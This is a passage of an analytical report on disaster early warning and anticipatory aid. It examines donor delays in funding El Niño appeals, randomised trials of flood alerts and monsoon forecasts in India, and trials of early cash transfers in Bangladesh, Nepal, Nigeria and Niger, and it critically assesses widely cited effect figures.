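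The programme was earlier than most famine relief, but not early enough to prevent hunger. For many families in Kotido, the cash came too late to count as anticipatory in the usual sense. The Observer reported that crops had already withered by the launch, and residents described malnourished children and hungry pupils struggling to learn. WFP's *Drought in Uganda’s Karamoja Region* describes a Kotido family that received early-action aid after its sorghum had failed. On 5 July, The Observer's *Fifteen dead as drought devastates Kotido, deepens hunger crisis* (2026) reported that the district had recorded at least 15 deaths from suspected hunger-related illness since June.

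The cash programme also reached few of the people in need. According to Oxfam, the IPC's hunger analysis put 473,000 people in Karamoja, or 32%, in phase 3 (crisis) or worse between April and July. The programme was large enough for about 6% of them. News reports such as Okiror's *Uganda begins emergency food handouts after 19 die from hunger* (2026) put the number facing malnutrition at 1.5 million, but going by the IPC percentage, that is roughly the region's whole population. Charles Ichogor, the government's representative in Kotido, said at the launch that nearly everyone there needed support.

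The larger response came from Uganda's own government. On 20 July, the prime minister's office announced food for 313,987 households, about 50 times as many as the cash programme covered. By then local officials had reported 19 deaths, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Parliament approved about $12 million for the food while foreign aid was declining, according to *Uganda Launches Food Aid as Hunger Deaths Rise* (2026). Each household was due to receive 30 kg of maize flour and beans, which would last a family of five 12 days if each person ate half a kilogram a day.

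The dates only partly support Roberts's account of Karamoja as a place where donors ignored the El Niño forecast. The rains began to fail in late April, well before the US agency declared El Niño in June. Money from the June appeal would have come too late to save the first crop, though it could have paid for food during the hungry months that followed.

The hunger forecast may also have given donors a reason to wait. The IPC expected conditions to improve with the harvest, leaving 352,000 people in crisis between August and February. Oxfam warned that any improvement would depend on rain, markets and timely help. Roberts reported that drought had destroyed about 98% of the region's crops by October. Later that month, the IPC projected in a new report that the number of Ugandans facing acute food insecurity would rise from 3.6 million to 4.4 million by the first half of 2027. The IPC expected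 refugees and people in Karamoja to suffer most, according to allAfrica's *UN Warns 3,6 Million Ugandans Facing Acute Food Insecurity* (2026).

### Why the money came late

Uncertainty about the forecast explains little of the delay in the global appeal. By mid-June the US agency gave a 63% chance of a very strong El Niño, according to Arab News' *UN food agencies seek $202m to shield 8.8 million people*. WFP says that each dollar spent early saves between $3 and $7. If those savings occur only when the disaster comes, then under the cost-loss rule early spending breaks even at a chance of disaster between 14% and 33%. The forecast chance was well above that range, so on these figures donors should have paid in June.

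The agencies asking for money supplied that savings ratio, so it may be too favourable. A strong El Niño doesn't bring drought everywhere, either. If a very strong one makes crops fail in a particular district half the time, the chance of it happening and causing crop failure there is 0.63 × 0.5, or about 32%. That is just below the break-even for the lower ratio and well above it for the higher one. A careful donor might therefore have held back the more expensive help in some districts. But the evidence for a strong El Niño grew over the summer, and if Roberts's figure is right, most of the money still had not come by late September.

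Aid cuts explain more, especially why the sums are small. Fletcher said in July that the humanitarian system was reeling from "deep cuts", such as the fall in German funding. Donors with less to spend also face a harder choice between people who may go hungry next year and the 225 million who are hungry now. But cuts can't be the whole explanation, because appeals were far from fully funded before them. According to Roberts, donors provided only about $2 billion of the $5 billion that agencies requested for the El Niño of 2015–16. Early payment is also still possible with a smaller budget, since the Red Cross fund's anticipatory spending grew even as the fund shrank.

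Donors' incentives are the explanation that best fits the timing, although there is little direct evidence for it. An official who pays in June may have to justify the spending if the rains turn out to be good, and may have little to show for it if the money prevents hunger. By September, the official can point to dead crops. Mags Gaynor, Ireland's ambassador to Uganda, described such a delay in Malawi's 2001 food crisis. Donors expected food prices to rise but did not react at once, and many families had sold their possessions by the time help came. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2025) found that donors' legal and institutional limits on risk hold back anticipatory action led by local groups. It studied who controls the money, not how quickly it arrives, so its finding supports this explanation only indirectly.

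In June 2026, FAO and WFP asked for money for 22 countries before most of the expected damage. The UN asked for money for Honduras later that year, after crops had failed. Donors faced the same El Niño and had much the same budgets in both cases. The June appeal had been open for 99 days on 25 September, and the Honduras appeal will have been open that long on 30 December. If donors have paid a much larger share of the Honduras appeal by then than they had of the June appeal after 99 days, that would suggest that they respond more to visible damage than to forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because an appeal for one country may be easier to fund than one for 22.

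Donors could avoid the delay by replacing future appeals with pledges that pay automatically, for example when the official forecast puts the chance of a very strong El Niño above 60%. The main objection is that the money would sit unused in most years while people elsewhere go hungry. A shared fund would reduce the amount left unused. Suppose ten countries each have a $4 million plan that triggers one year in four. Funding every plan separately would tie up $40 million. If the triggers are independent, a shared fund of $20 million, which covers five plans in the same year, would be enough in 98% of years.

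That assumption fails in a strong El Niño, which can bring drought or floods to many of the ten countries in the same year. A shared fund large enough for ordinary years could then run out when people need it most. Donors would have to hold more cash for El Niño years or arrange insurance or credit in advance, as WFP already does for some of its plans.

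## Do forecasts and warnings reduce harm on their own?

To find out what better information alone changes for people in a disaster's path, researchers need to compare two groups with the same hazard, houses and savings that differ only in what they are told. The surest way to get such groups is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which villages receive the information.

Counting deaths before and after a country sets up a warning system doesn't give such a comparison. Governments tend to set up these systems just after a disaster, when recent deaths are unusually high. Suppose floods in a valley kill 2 people in a normal year, but a severe flood, which has a 5% chance of happening each year, kills 100. If the government sets up a system just after the only severe flood in five years, deaths over those years averaged about 22 a year. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the next five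 years bring no severe flood. The average would then fall to 2, a drop of more than 90%, even if nobody heard a warning. Better houses, roads, hospitals and storm shelters may also reduce deaths over the same years.

"Better information" also means different things in different studies. A trial in the Indian state of Telangana gave farmers a forecast they would not otherwise have had. American studies examine the effects of more accurate forecasts. The main flood trial, in the Indian state of Bihar, tests a better way of delivering the same forecast.

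### Flood alerts and village volunteers in Bihar

Google began sending flood alerts to Android phones in India in 2018. A 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in Bihar found that only about one person in five used a smartphone, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. In 2021 Google and a local charity, Yuganter, added paid volunteers who pass on each alert by loudspeaker, phone, text message and home visits.

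Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered the trial as *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*. It covers 319 panchayats, local councils of two to five villages each. A computer assigned 160 of them to have volunteers and 159 to have none. Smartphone owners in both groups get Google's alerts, so the trial measures what volunteers add to a phone alert but can't show the benefit of the forecast compared with no forecast.

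The volunteers made a large difference to who heard the warnings. *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the research firm IDinsight, gives early results for two flood seasons. IDinsight surveyed 5,582 households for the trial after the 2023 season.

| Effect of having volunteers | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 | 3.52 |
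| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive one before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The extra alerts are increases of 294% and 503%, so households without volunteers received fewer than one alert per season on average. The other percentages are relative. For example, if 20% of people without volunteers trusted the alerts completely in 2023, about 38% of those with volunteers did.

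There is less evidence that people acted on the alerts. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that "inland" households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective steps before a flood than inland households without them, but this result covers only part of the sample. Alerts may add less for people who live beside the river and can see the water rising. Jogender Yadav, a villager who got no warning in 2022, told the researchers that villagers can tell from the river itself when a flood is coming.

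IDinsight also reports better preparation among the households that received the most alerts. This comparison is weaker because the study randomised which panchayats had volunteers, but not which households received the most alerts. Volunteers may first alert families who are already well organised.

Households in panchayats with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries, which IDinsight reports as falls of 35.5% and 8.9% respectively. Both percentages imply a starting amount of about 19,400 rupees, so they are probably shares of a household's total medical spending. If so, the combined savings would be 44% of that spending, or roughly $100 per household.

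This is a very large effect for a warning, and IDinsight gives no margin of error, even though a few long hospital stays can change the average a lot. The volunteers may also have done more than pass on information, since their training covered wider outreach. If they reminded families to store clean water, for instance, some of the saving came from the reminder.

Among the households with the worst flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being, enough to move a household from the middle of the ranking to about the 56th percentile. Households with volunteers were also less likely to take out loans, mortgage what they owned or cut back on essentials.

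The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saves households between $12.14 and $36.43 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding. The upper figure is three times the lower one, which suggests that the range reflects different assumptions rather than survey uncertainty. If severe floods come one year in four and the programme saves nothing in other years, the average return falls to between $3 and $9 per dollar, which would still be very good.

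The trial provides little evidence about deaths because flood deaths are rare. According to J-PAL, floods killed over 16,000 of the more than 600 million people in the Ganges–Brahmaputra basin between 2000 and 2010, or fewer than 3 per million a year. At that rate, the roughly 28,000 people in the surveyed households would average one flood death every 13 years. The 319 panchayats have 3.6 million people in total, according to Jagnani and Pande in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*. They would have about ten flood deaths a year, five in each group. Even if volunteers halved the deaths in their group, a few seasons of data would not be enough to distinguish that from chance. Bihar's rate is probably higher because it floods more than most of the basin, but it would have to be many times higher for the trial to detect such an effect.

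Earlier work by Yale and Google came closer to testing the effect of the alert itself. Fortune (2020) reported a preliminary finding that an alert doubled the chance that someone in India took protective action, and that about 65% of recipients did so. But people who receive phone alerts own smartphones and are probably richer and better educated than people who don't, so some of the difference in protective action may have existed before any alert went out.

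### Forecasts of the monsoon's arrival in Telangana

Farmers decide what and how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) use past harvests to estimate that rains arriving three weeks late cut Indian rice yields by 2–3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6%, even when the season's total rainfall is the same.

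In 2022 researchers tested whether a forecast of the monsoon's arrival would help. They randomly assigned 250 villages in the districts of Medak and Mahabubnagar, offering 100 a forecast, 50 insurance against a late monsoon and 100 nothing. They left out well-irrigated villages, where the date of the rains matters less, and surveyed about five households in each village they included.

The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research about 40 days before the rains. It had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years. Survey staff working with a well-known crop research institute delivered it in person. It correctly predicted an average season, with rain starting between 11 and 19 June and then a dry spell.

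The researchers measured farmers' expectations by giving each farmer ten beans to spread over the two-week periods of the local calendar, putting more beans on the periods when they thought the rains were more likely to start. After the forecast went out, farmers without it were off by about ten days on average and farmers with it by about seven. Farmers who received the forecast moved part of the way towards it, which is sensible when using a source for the first time. Neighbours in the same villages who did not receive it showed no sign of having learned it from those who did.

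Because the forecast was for an average year, it was bad news for some farmers and good news for others.

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Change in land planted |
|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | A worse season than expected | 22% less |
| An average monsoon | No news | None |
| A late monsoon | A better season than expected | 21% more |

The increases and decreases nearly cancel out, so the average across all farmers would show almost no effect from the forecast. Farmers who had expected late rains were also 36% more likely to grow a crop for sale, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*.

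It is less clear which farmers ended up better off. Across all the farmers offered the forecast, food spending per person rose by 7%, or about 93 cents a month, compared with the $13.22 that the comparison group spent over 30 days. An index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are only just statistically significant (p = 0.040 and p = 0.048).

J-PAL estimates that farm profits rose by $493 among farmers who had expected late rains and fell by $341 among those who had expected early ones, though it calls these estimates imprecise. The second group also earned about $80 more from other businesses, but that estimate is just as uncertain. If these estimates are right, farmers who cut back because of a correct forecast lost money. This is puzzling because, as Burlig and colleagues argue, cutting back should have protected them from investing too much in a mediocre season.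 Floods in July disrupted the harvest, and the results fit that argument better when the flooded farms are excluded. But across the full sample, Burlig and colleagues found that output rose among farmers who had expected late rains, while farm profits did not.

The trial also covers only one year, and the forecast was right that year. Based on its past record, it would be wrong in about one year in four. A farmer who planted a fifth more land because of a wrong forecast could lose the seed and the money borrowed to buy it, and might ignore the next forecast. A fair estimate of the forecast's value has to include the years when it is wrong.

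### How the Telangana result became an AI success story

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* credits an AI forecasting system with helping small farmers in Telangana, some of whom gained "net savings" of up to $560, according to Telangana Today (2026). EPIC India, the Indian arm of an energy and climate institute at the University of Chicago, names the districts as Medak and Mahbubnagar, the same two as in the trial. If the World Bank means this trial, it is wrong to call the system AI, because the Potsdam forecast uses a statistical method, published in 2016, to predict the start of the monsoon from signs in the preceding months' climate data.

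The $560 in "net savings" may also be money in hand minus money owed, rather than a cut in costs, because the trial included households' savings and debts among its measures of welfare. According to the account on EPIC India's site, some farmers reduced their costs by as much as a third, whereas Telangana Today reports that they increased their spending by a third. Telangana Today's version matches the trial, in which farmers who had expected a short season spent 34% more before the harvest.

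The University of Chicago claims that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". That is hard to reconcile with a 7% rise in food spending and estimated profits that rose for some farmers and fell for others.

### India's forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry used AI to forecast the monsoon's local arrival and texted the forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, two to four weeks ahead. A pilot the year before had reached 9.45 million, according to *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* by Precision Development (PxD), a charity that sends farmers advice by phone.

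The forecasts came from a University of Chicago team that combined two models, ECMWF's AIFS and Google's NeuralGCM. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) credits India's weather service with supplying 125 years of rain-gauge data. The 2025 season was a demanding test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models captured this pattern in forecasts started on 20 May, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). A warning of the pause was useful because a farmer who sowed at the first rain could have lost the seedlings in the dry spell.

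It is unclear how many farmers used the forecast. Agri Times reports that in surveys by government call centres in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. But farmers adjust their planting to the weather every year, and the surveys had no comparison group to show how many would have done so without a message. Some farmers may also have given the answer they thought a government caller wanted.

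In Odisha, an eastern state, the programme did include a randomised comparison. The state government's phone system could not call everyone, so 57 administrative blocks were picked at random for recorded voice calls, and about 60 others got none. But farmers in all the blocks were due to receive the text messages (Harigaya, 2025, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*). Like the Bihar trial, this one tests how the forecast is delivered, not the forecast itself. If the two groups have the same outcomes, the texts alone may have been enough, or neither the texts nor the calls may have worked. The trial's registry entry contains no results.

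The 2026 season may have been a better test of a forecast's value than an average year like 2022. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon forecast in May (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). On 15 May the service predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, on 26 May, five days early, but it came late. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes erratic June rain and weak local advice that left small farmers little time to sow. Even a correct date for Kerala would have been of little use elsewhere, because the monsoon's arrival there has almost no correlation with its arrival in other parts of India, according to research cited by Burlig and colleagues. There appears to be no published estimate of how the 2026 forecasts affected farmers' harvests or incomes.

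Other trials of weather messages have had mixed results. The Innovation Commission (2025), which reviewed them, reports that farmers in Colombia who received forecasts and prices by text message cut their labour costs by $103 each, though this estimate is imprecise. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, similar messages did not change what farmers did.

Donors are expanding these programmes anyway. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to bring weather and crop-disease forecasts to 100 million farmers within three years (OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). That is 60 cents per farmer, so even a small benefit would justify the cost. It is unclear whether a text message has the same effect as the visits in Telangana, where people from a trusted institute explained the forecast's record to each farmer in person. Two of the groups receiving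 the money, Precision Development and the University of Chicago, are also involved in the Odisha trial, which is a reason to want independent evaluations as well.

### What more accurate forecasts have done in the United States

Trials are too small to measure deaths, but economists can use forecast errors in a large country as a natural experiment. They can compare equally hot days that differ only in whether forecasters predicted the heat. If, over many such comparisons, more people die on the days forecasters missed, the lack of an accurate forecast is the likely cause.

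In *Fatal Errors*, Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine (2023) used 12 years of American death records and temperature forecasts to study how forecast errors affect deaths. More people died when the forecast was too mild, but deaths did not fall when it was too extreme. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel out, and more accurate forecasts would save lives. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving forecast errors would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

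The best evidence that accuracy by itself reduces damage comes from *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, a study of major American hurricanes by Renato Molina and Ivan Rudik (2024). Governments spent more on protection before the storm where forecasters predicted stronger winds, and damage was greater where forecasters underestimated the winds. Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements in forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of a hurricane by 19%, or about $5 billion per storm.

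This evidence comes from a rich country, however. An American who learns that tomorrow will be dangerously hot can usually turn on an air conditioner, and a county expecting a hurricane can pay for pumps and sandbags. A street vendor in Lagos may have no air conditioning and be unable to afford a day off work. Burlig and colleagues also point out that trust in official information is much higher in the United States, where most research on forecasts has taken place.

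Other differences could make better forecasts more useful in poor countries. Forecasts in many of these countries are less accurate, so they have more room to improve, and more people live in houses that a storm can destroy. Better forecasts probably reduce harm there too, but nobody can calculate by how much from American data. Repeating the studies in poor countries would require daily death records and archived forecasts, and the countries with the fewest weather stations often lack complete death records as well.

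### Where the headline figures come from

Announcements about early warning usually cite at least one of three figures, and none of them is a direct measurement of what warnings do.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours' notice cuts damage by 30% | Global Commission on Adaptation, *Adapt Now* (2019) | Expert estimate |
| 12 hours' notice cuts flash-flood damage by 60% | Original study unclear | Estimate of unknown quality |
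| Good warning systems go with one-sixth the disaster deaths | UN status reports on early warning | Correlation between countries |

The commission, a group of political and business leaders, applied its 30% figure to both storms and heatwaves. A single figure is unlikely to be right for both, because storms mostly damage property and heatwaves mostly damage health. The commission was arguing for investment and did not itself measure the effect.

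Estimates like this usually start from what a household could save if it used the time well. A well-known example is a curve that Harold Day drew in 1970 for homes in the Susquehanna basin in the eastern United States. It levels off at about 35% of flood damage, however long the notice, because people can carry a television upstairs but can't move the walls. It also assumes that everyone gets the warning and responds. Whether the commission's figure descends from this curve is unclear, but it needs the same correction:

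average reduction = share of events with a warning × share of people who act × reduction for those who act

If forecasters catch 60% of storms, a third of people act on the warnings, and acting reduces a person's losses by 30%, then the warnings prevent about 6% of all storm damage (0.60 × 0.33 × 30%). This may still be worth far more than the warnings cost.

The 60% figure for flash floods appears in Google's announcement of its urban forecasts, where Zlydenko and Cohen use it as proof that warnings work. They also say that flash floods typically come within six hours of heavy rain. A 12-hour warning therefore has to go out before the rain falls, when forecasters know least about which street or valley it will hit. Twelve hours may be enough to save much property, but few places have ever had reliable notice that early, so the figure can't be based on much experience. It is also odd that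 12 hours' notice would save twice as much as the commission says 24 hours would.

The mortality ratio uses real deaths, but countries assess their own warning systems. Those with fuller systems also tend to be richer, and that alone could produce a ratio of six. Suppose warnings have no effect at all, and disasters kill 0.5 people per 100,000 in countries with sturdy houses and 6 per 100,000 in countries with flimsy ones. Of 20 equally large countries with good warning systems, 19 have sturdy houses, while of 20 with weak systems, only 5 do. The average death rates are

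Good systems: (19 × 0.5 + 1 × 6) / 20 = 0.775

Weak systems: (5 × 0.5 + 15 × 6) / 20 = 4.625

and the second is six times the first. The UN's own ratio has also moved around. It was eight in the 2022 report and nearly six a year later. The value of warnings can't have changed that much in a year, so the ratio probably depends heavily on which countries fall into each group and on whether one of them has just had a catastrophe.

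A better estimate of what warnings achieve on their own would come from a trial in which some villages get a warning, others get none, and nobody gets anything else. The Xylom reports that GiveDirectly's planned trial in Bangladesh includes a warning-only group and a group with no intervention, and that farmers will receive warnings four days ahead. Withholding a warning that could save lives is hard to defend if everyone could have it. But new systems rarely reach everyone at once, and while a government is still expanding one, as Odisha was, drawing lots is a fair way to decide which villages go first.

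## Does aid sent before or during a disaster reduce harm?

There are three reasons a family that receives $50 just before a flood may do better than one that receives nothing: it has more money, the money arrives sooner than ordinary relief would, and a forecast may have picked a good time to send it. Evaluations often report the combined effect as the benefit of anticipatory action. The invented figures below separate the three effects by counting the days over four months when a family has enough to eat.

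| When the family receives $50 | Days with enough food, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80 |
| Two months after the flood | 86 |
| On a fixed date before the flood season | 89 |
| When a forecast crosses the trigger | 90 |

Comparing the top and bottom rows gives a benefit of 10 days. Six of those days come from receiving cash at all, three from receiving it earlier and one from timing it by the forecast. A more accurate river model could increase only the benefit from forecast timing.

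### Cash or no cash in Bangladesh's 2020 floods

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka each (about $53, enough for about two weeks' food) to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the river peaked at the main gauge. Similar payments after the 2019 floods had taken 100 days. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely than comparison households to go a whole day without eating during the flood (18% compared with about 28%).

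The researchers compared recipients with households that WFP had left out. WFP's staff had only days to check names by phone and had a contract with only one mobile-money company, bKash, so they left out households that they couldn't reach or that had no working bKash account. WFP did not choose the recipients by lottery, but the researchers argued that a dormant account has little to do with how badly a flood affects its owner.

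The headline figure has grown with each version of the study. It was 52% in *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) and 62% in the published version, *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026). Every version studied the same flood and payments, so the changes come from the analysis. The later versions dropped the households WFP had failed to reach by phone, and the last one compared households within the same village instead of across a group of villages.

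Other results reversed between versions. The 2021 version found that adults in recipient households ate better three months later, but that these households had not prepared significantly more for the flood. The 2026 version found more preparation but no significant difference in adults' diets at three months. Every version found that the cash helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, especially because the figure for days without food is based on what people remembered five months later.

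The other gains in the 2026 version are modest. About 21% of recipients moved livestock to safety, compared with 17% of other households. Three months after the flood, 84% of recipients' children had eaten three meals the day before, compared with 80% of children in other households. Recipients rated their lives at about 2.4 out of 10, compared with 2.0 for non-recipients. By five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in recipient households were eating clearly better than those in other households. It is odd that a payment worth two weeks' food had that effect at five months but not at three.

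Recipients also had slightly more schooling than the comparison group, and nobody had recorded either group's income or wealth before the flood. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the results for children's meals and life satisfaction remained statistically significant, but those for preparation and lost property did not. The payment may also have worked partly as a warning, because only 60% of the comparison households had received a warning.

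Some recipients got their money closer to the local flood peak than others, so the researchers also estimated the effect of getting it one day earlier. The 2021 version found better diets among adults. The 2024 version found improvements in adults' diets and borrowing, while the 2026 version instead found more meals for children and higher life satisfaction. Chance would tend to produce shifting results like these. With eight independent outcomes and no real effect, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The 2026 results are not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

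The study therefore measures the effect of early cash compared with no cash. The researchers had hoped to compare early cash with cash paid after the flood, but had to abandon this because WFP had selected the later recipients differently.

The Bangladesh Red Crescent paid the same sum to 3,789 households in the first days of July, two weeks before the flood peaked. According to Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods?*, the Red Crescent later surveyed 222 recipient households and 222 similar households that had received only ordinary relief. It found that 27% of recipient households had evacuated adults, compared with 11% of the others. Recipients lost 9% of their cows and calves, while the others lost 22%.

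But the flood had stopped someone from working in 97% of recipient households and only 86% of the others. The cash is unlikely to have caused this difference, unless people lost work by evacuating. If the flood hit recipients harder, the study understates the benefit of the cash. If the groups differed in some other way, the study could overstate or understate the benefit. The finding on cattle is also uncertain, because only 42% of households kept any, about 93 households in each group, and Pople and colleagues found no difference in losses of large livestock during the same floods.

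### The same sum at different times

A better way to measure the effect of timing is to give everyone the same amount and choose by lottery when each person is paid. Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (*Fast Action for Floods*, 2025) did this with WFP in Nepal and Bangladesh. Every household received a flood warning and one payment.

| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
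| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early payments began | 2 days after the flood peak | 2 days before the flood peak |
| Later payments | About 6 weeks after the peak | About 1 month after the peak; a third group, 2 months after |
| Early group's lead in food consumption score soon after the flood | 6% | 1%, which could be chance |
| Early group's lead in share of households with an acceptable diet | 8.3 points | 2.2 points, which could be chance |

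The food consumption score measures how often a household ate each kind of food in the past week and gives more weight to nutritious foods. Across the two countries combined, the early group's score was 2.4% higher a few weeks after the payment, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The early group ate meat on 12% more days and was less likely to cut meals or borrow food. Its score for anxiety and depression was 0.10 standard deviations better, and its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. In Bangladesh, it had also borrowed $9 less.

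The first survey measured these gains before the later group had received any money, so it compares cash with no cash yet, as the 2020 study did. The second survey, done after the later group had been paid, tests the effect of timing. If early payment only moves the benefit forward, the later group should then be ahead, because it was paid more recently. Christian and colleagues found no significant difference in food or mental health. They conclude that families paid early had several better weeks and were no worse off later.

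The combined data support this fairly well. The early group led by 1.1 points in the first survey and by 0.9 points in the second. The margin of error for the second survey rules out a deficit of more than about 0.4 points.

The evidence from Nepal alone is weaker. The margin of error in the second survey there runs from the later group leading by 2.7 points to the early group leading by 2.6. The early group initially led by 2.9 points, so the later group could have closed nearly all of that gap. The researchers also visited about a month after the early payment but six weeks after the later one, by which time some of the later group's gain may have faded.

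According to the paper, both gaps in Bangladesh were about two weeks. But in the public data file, described in Christian (2025), *Forecast Based Anticipatory Action Impact Evaluation 2024*, the second survey is dated from 23 July to 15 August. Those dates may be wrong, but if they are right, some people in the later group answered before their money came in early August, which would make early payment look better than it was.

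At the second survey, the third Bangladeshi group was still waiting for its money. Households paid six weeks earlier scored 2.2 points higher than this group, so the early payment was clearly still having an effect. Households paid two weeks earlier scored 1.1 points higher than the waiting group, a difference that could be due to chance. By the last survey, when everyone had been paid, the three groups had similar diets and mental health.

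Christian and colleagues found no lasting effect on farming, wages or migration in either country. Early cash gave families worthwhile relief during a bad period, but there is little sign that it changed how well they recovered.

### Nigeria and Niger

In 2022, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), a charity, ran another trial in Adamawa State, Nigeria, when heavy rain and water released from a dam in Cameroon flooded the Benue valley (IRC, 2023). *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared 725 households that received a lump sum before the flood with 725 that received the same sum afterwards. Google's charitable arm paid for the project.

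Families paid early prepared more, invested more in things such as farm tools and animals, and relied less on harmful ways of coping, according to the International Rescue Committee. The result for preparation doesn't show the effect of paying early rather than late, because the other families had not yet been paid when they were preparing. The result for investment has a similar problem, because the later group had only about a month to buy a goat or a plough before the final survey in December, while the early group had much longer. *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the later payment came in early November, about two months behind schedule, because the floods lasted so long and staff couldn't reach the villages.

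Such delays are common in disaster relief, so the comparison is realistic. But it shows the advantage of early cash over very late cash, and cash paid promptly after the flood might have provided much of the same benefit.

Earlier aid is less clearly better in a drought. Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025), in *The Earlier the Better?*, point out that poor rural families may have good reason to eat more in some seasons than others, because food prices and the need for farm work change through the year. A family that will do its hardest work in July may prefer to receive money in June rather than March.

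*Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, a set of slides, reports a randomised trial in Niger that compared large payments before the lean season, the months when last year's food runs out, with the usual payments during it. The early payments tended to have larger effects. Satellite data on a drought that had already begun triggered them, so this trial too tests the speed of aid and not forecasting.

An older study, Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger*, tested whether starting cash payments two months earlier would reduce acute malnutrition in young children. Families' access to food improved for a while, but the study found no evidence that the earlier payments reduced malnutrition. The flood trials in Nepal and Bangladesh recorded what families ate but not whether children were malnourished, so they cannot show whether aid reduced child malnutrition there.

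Reviews of the wider literature favour anticipatory action. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises a WFP review of 16 studies in which anticipatory action consistently improved food consumption. It also reports returns 1.5 to 2 times those of ordinary relief, but notes that studies calculate costs so differently that they are hard to compare. A second review, by the Start Network of charities, found no study that followed families for more than six months. The Nepal trial followed families for longer than any of those studies, with its last survey nearly eight months after the flood.

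### What the forecast added

None of these trials included a group that received the same money on a date chosen without a forecast. The Nepal trial comes closest to showing what such a group might have gained. Its early payments began two days after the flood peaked, and the gain came from having the families' names, the money and the payment system ready. An agency with the same preparations could have paid them just as soon by watching a river gauge.

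The forecasts in the Nepal and Bangladesh trials came from GloFAS and the national weather and flood services, not from Google's machine-learning model. The results don't show whether a more accurate model would have helped families more.

Aid sent on the basis of a forecast can also go to households that don't flood. Christian and colleagues did not test this, because WFP chose the recipients in every group before the flood. In ordinary relief, an agency can first see which houses flooded. Suppose it can then give every payment to a flooded household, and that cash is worth nothing to anyone else. If only half the households paid early are then flooded, early cash has to do more than twice as much good per flooded household to be the better choice. The table applies this calculation to the survey results.

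| Flood | Households with water in the home | How much more good early cash would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 | 87% | 1.1 times as much |
| Nepal, 2022 | 47% | 2.1 times as much |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | 39% | 2.6 times as much |

These figures are upper limits, because cash helps a poor family even without a flood and relief agencies also make mistakes when they send aid after one. A flood can also ruin people without entering their homes. In Nepal, 68% of households reported damage to crops in the field. But the table shows why the 2020 result, when nearly everyone on WFP's list was flooded, can't simply be applied to places where the forecast is less certain or the flooding is patchier.

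In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique for the second time, a Google forecast showed a river rising to dangerous levels, and the American cash charity GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages. Severe floods never reached those villages, but they did reach some nearby ones. Staff could also see that the storm would probably do most damage much further north. GiveDirectly had not registered anyone in those nearby villages or further north, so a perfect forecast would have prevented the payments to villages that escaped severe flooding but would not have enabled the charity to pay people in the areas that were hit.

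GiveDirectly published a detailed account of this failure, which few charities do. It pointed out that 90% of the recipients had lived through a significant flood in the previous year. They were poor and could use the money, so the roughly $940,000 was not wasted, but timing the payments by forecast added no benefit.

### GiveDirectly's payments in Nigeria

The charity tried again in 2024 in Kogi State, Nigeria, with many more people registered in advance. Engineers turned Google's Flood Hub forecasts into maps of the area likely to flood. A community qualified for cash when the forecast showed at least 20% of its land under water. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that incomes more than doubled and food insecurity fell by 90%.

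The article's summary also says that over 4,600 people received $105 before the flood peaked on 21 October, but the article's own details show that only 3,250 did. GiveDirectly paid them between 29 August and 6 October. It paid the other 1,400 on 24 October, after it had stopped payments in two areas to check identities.

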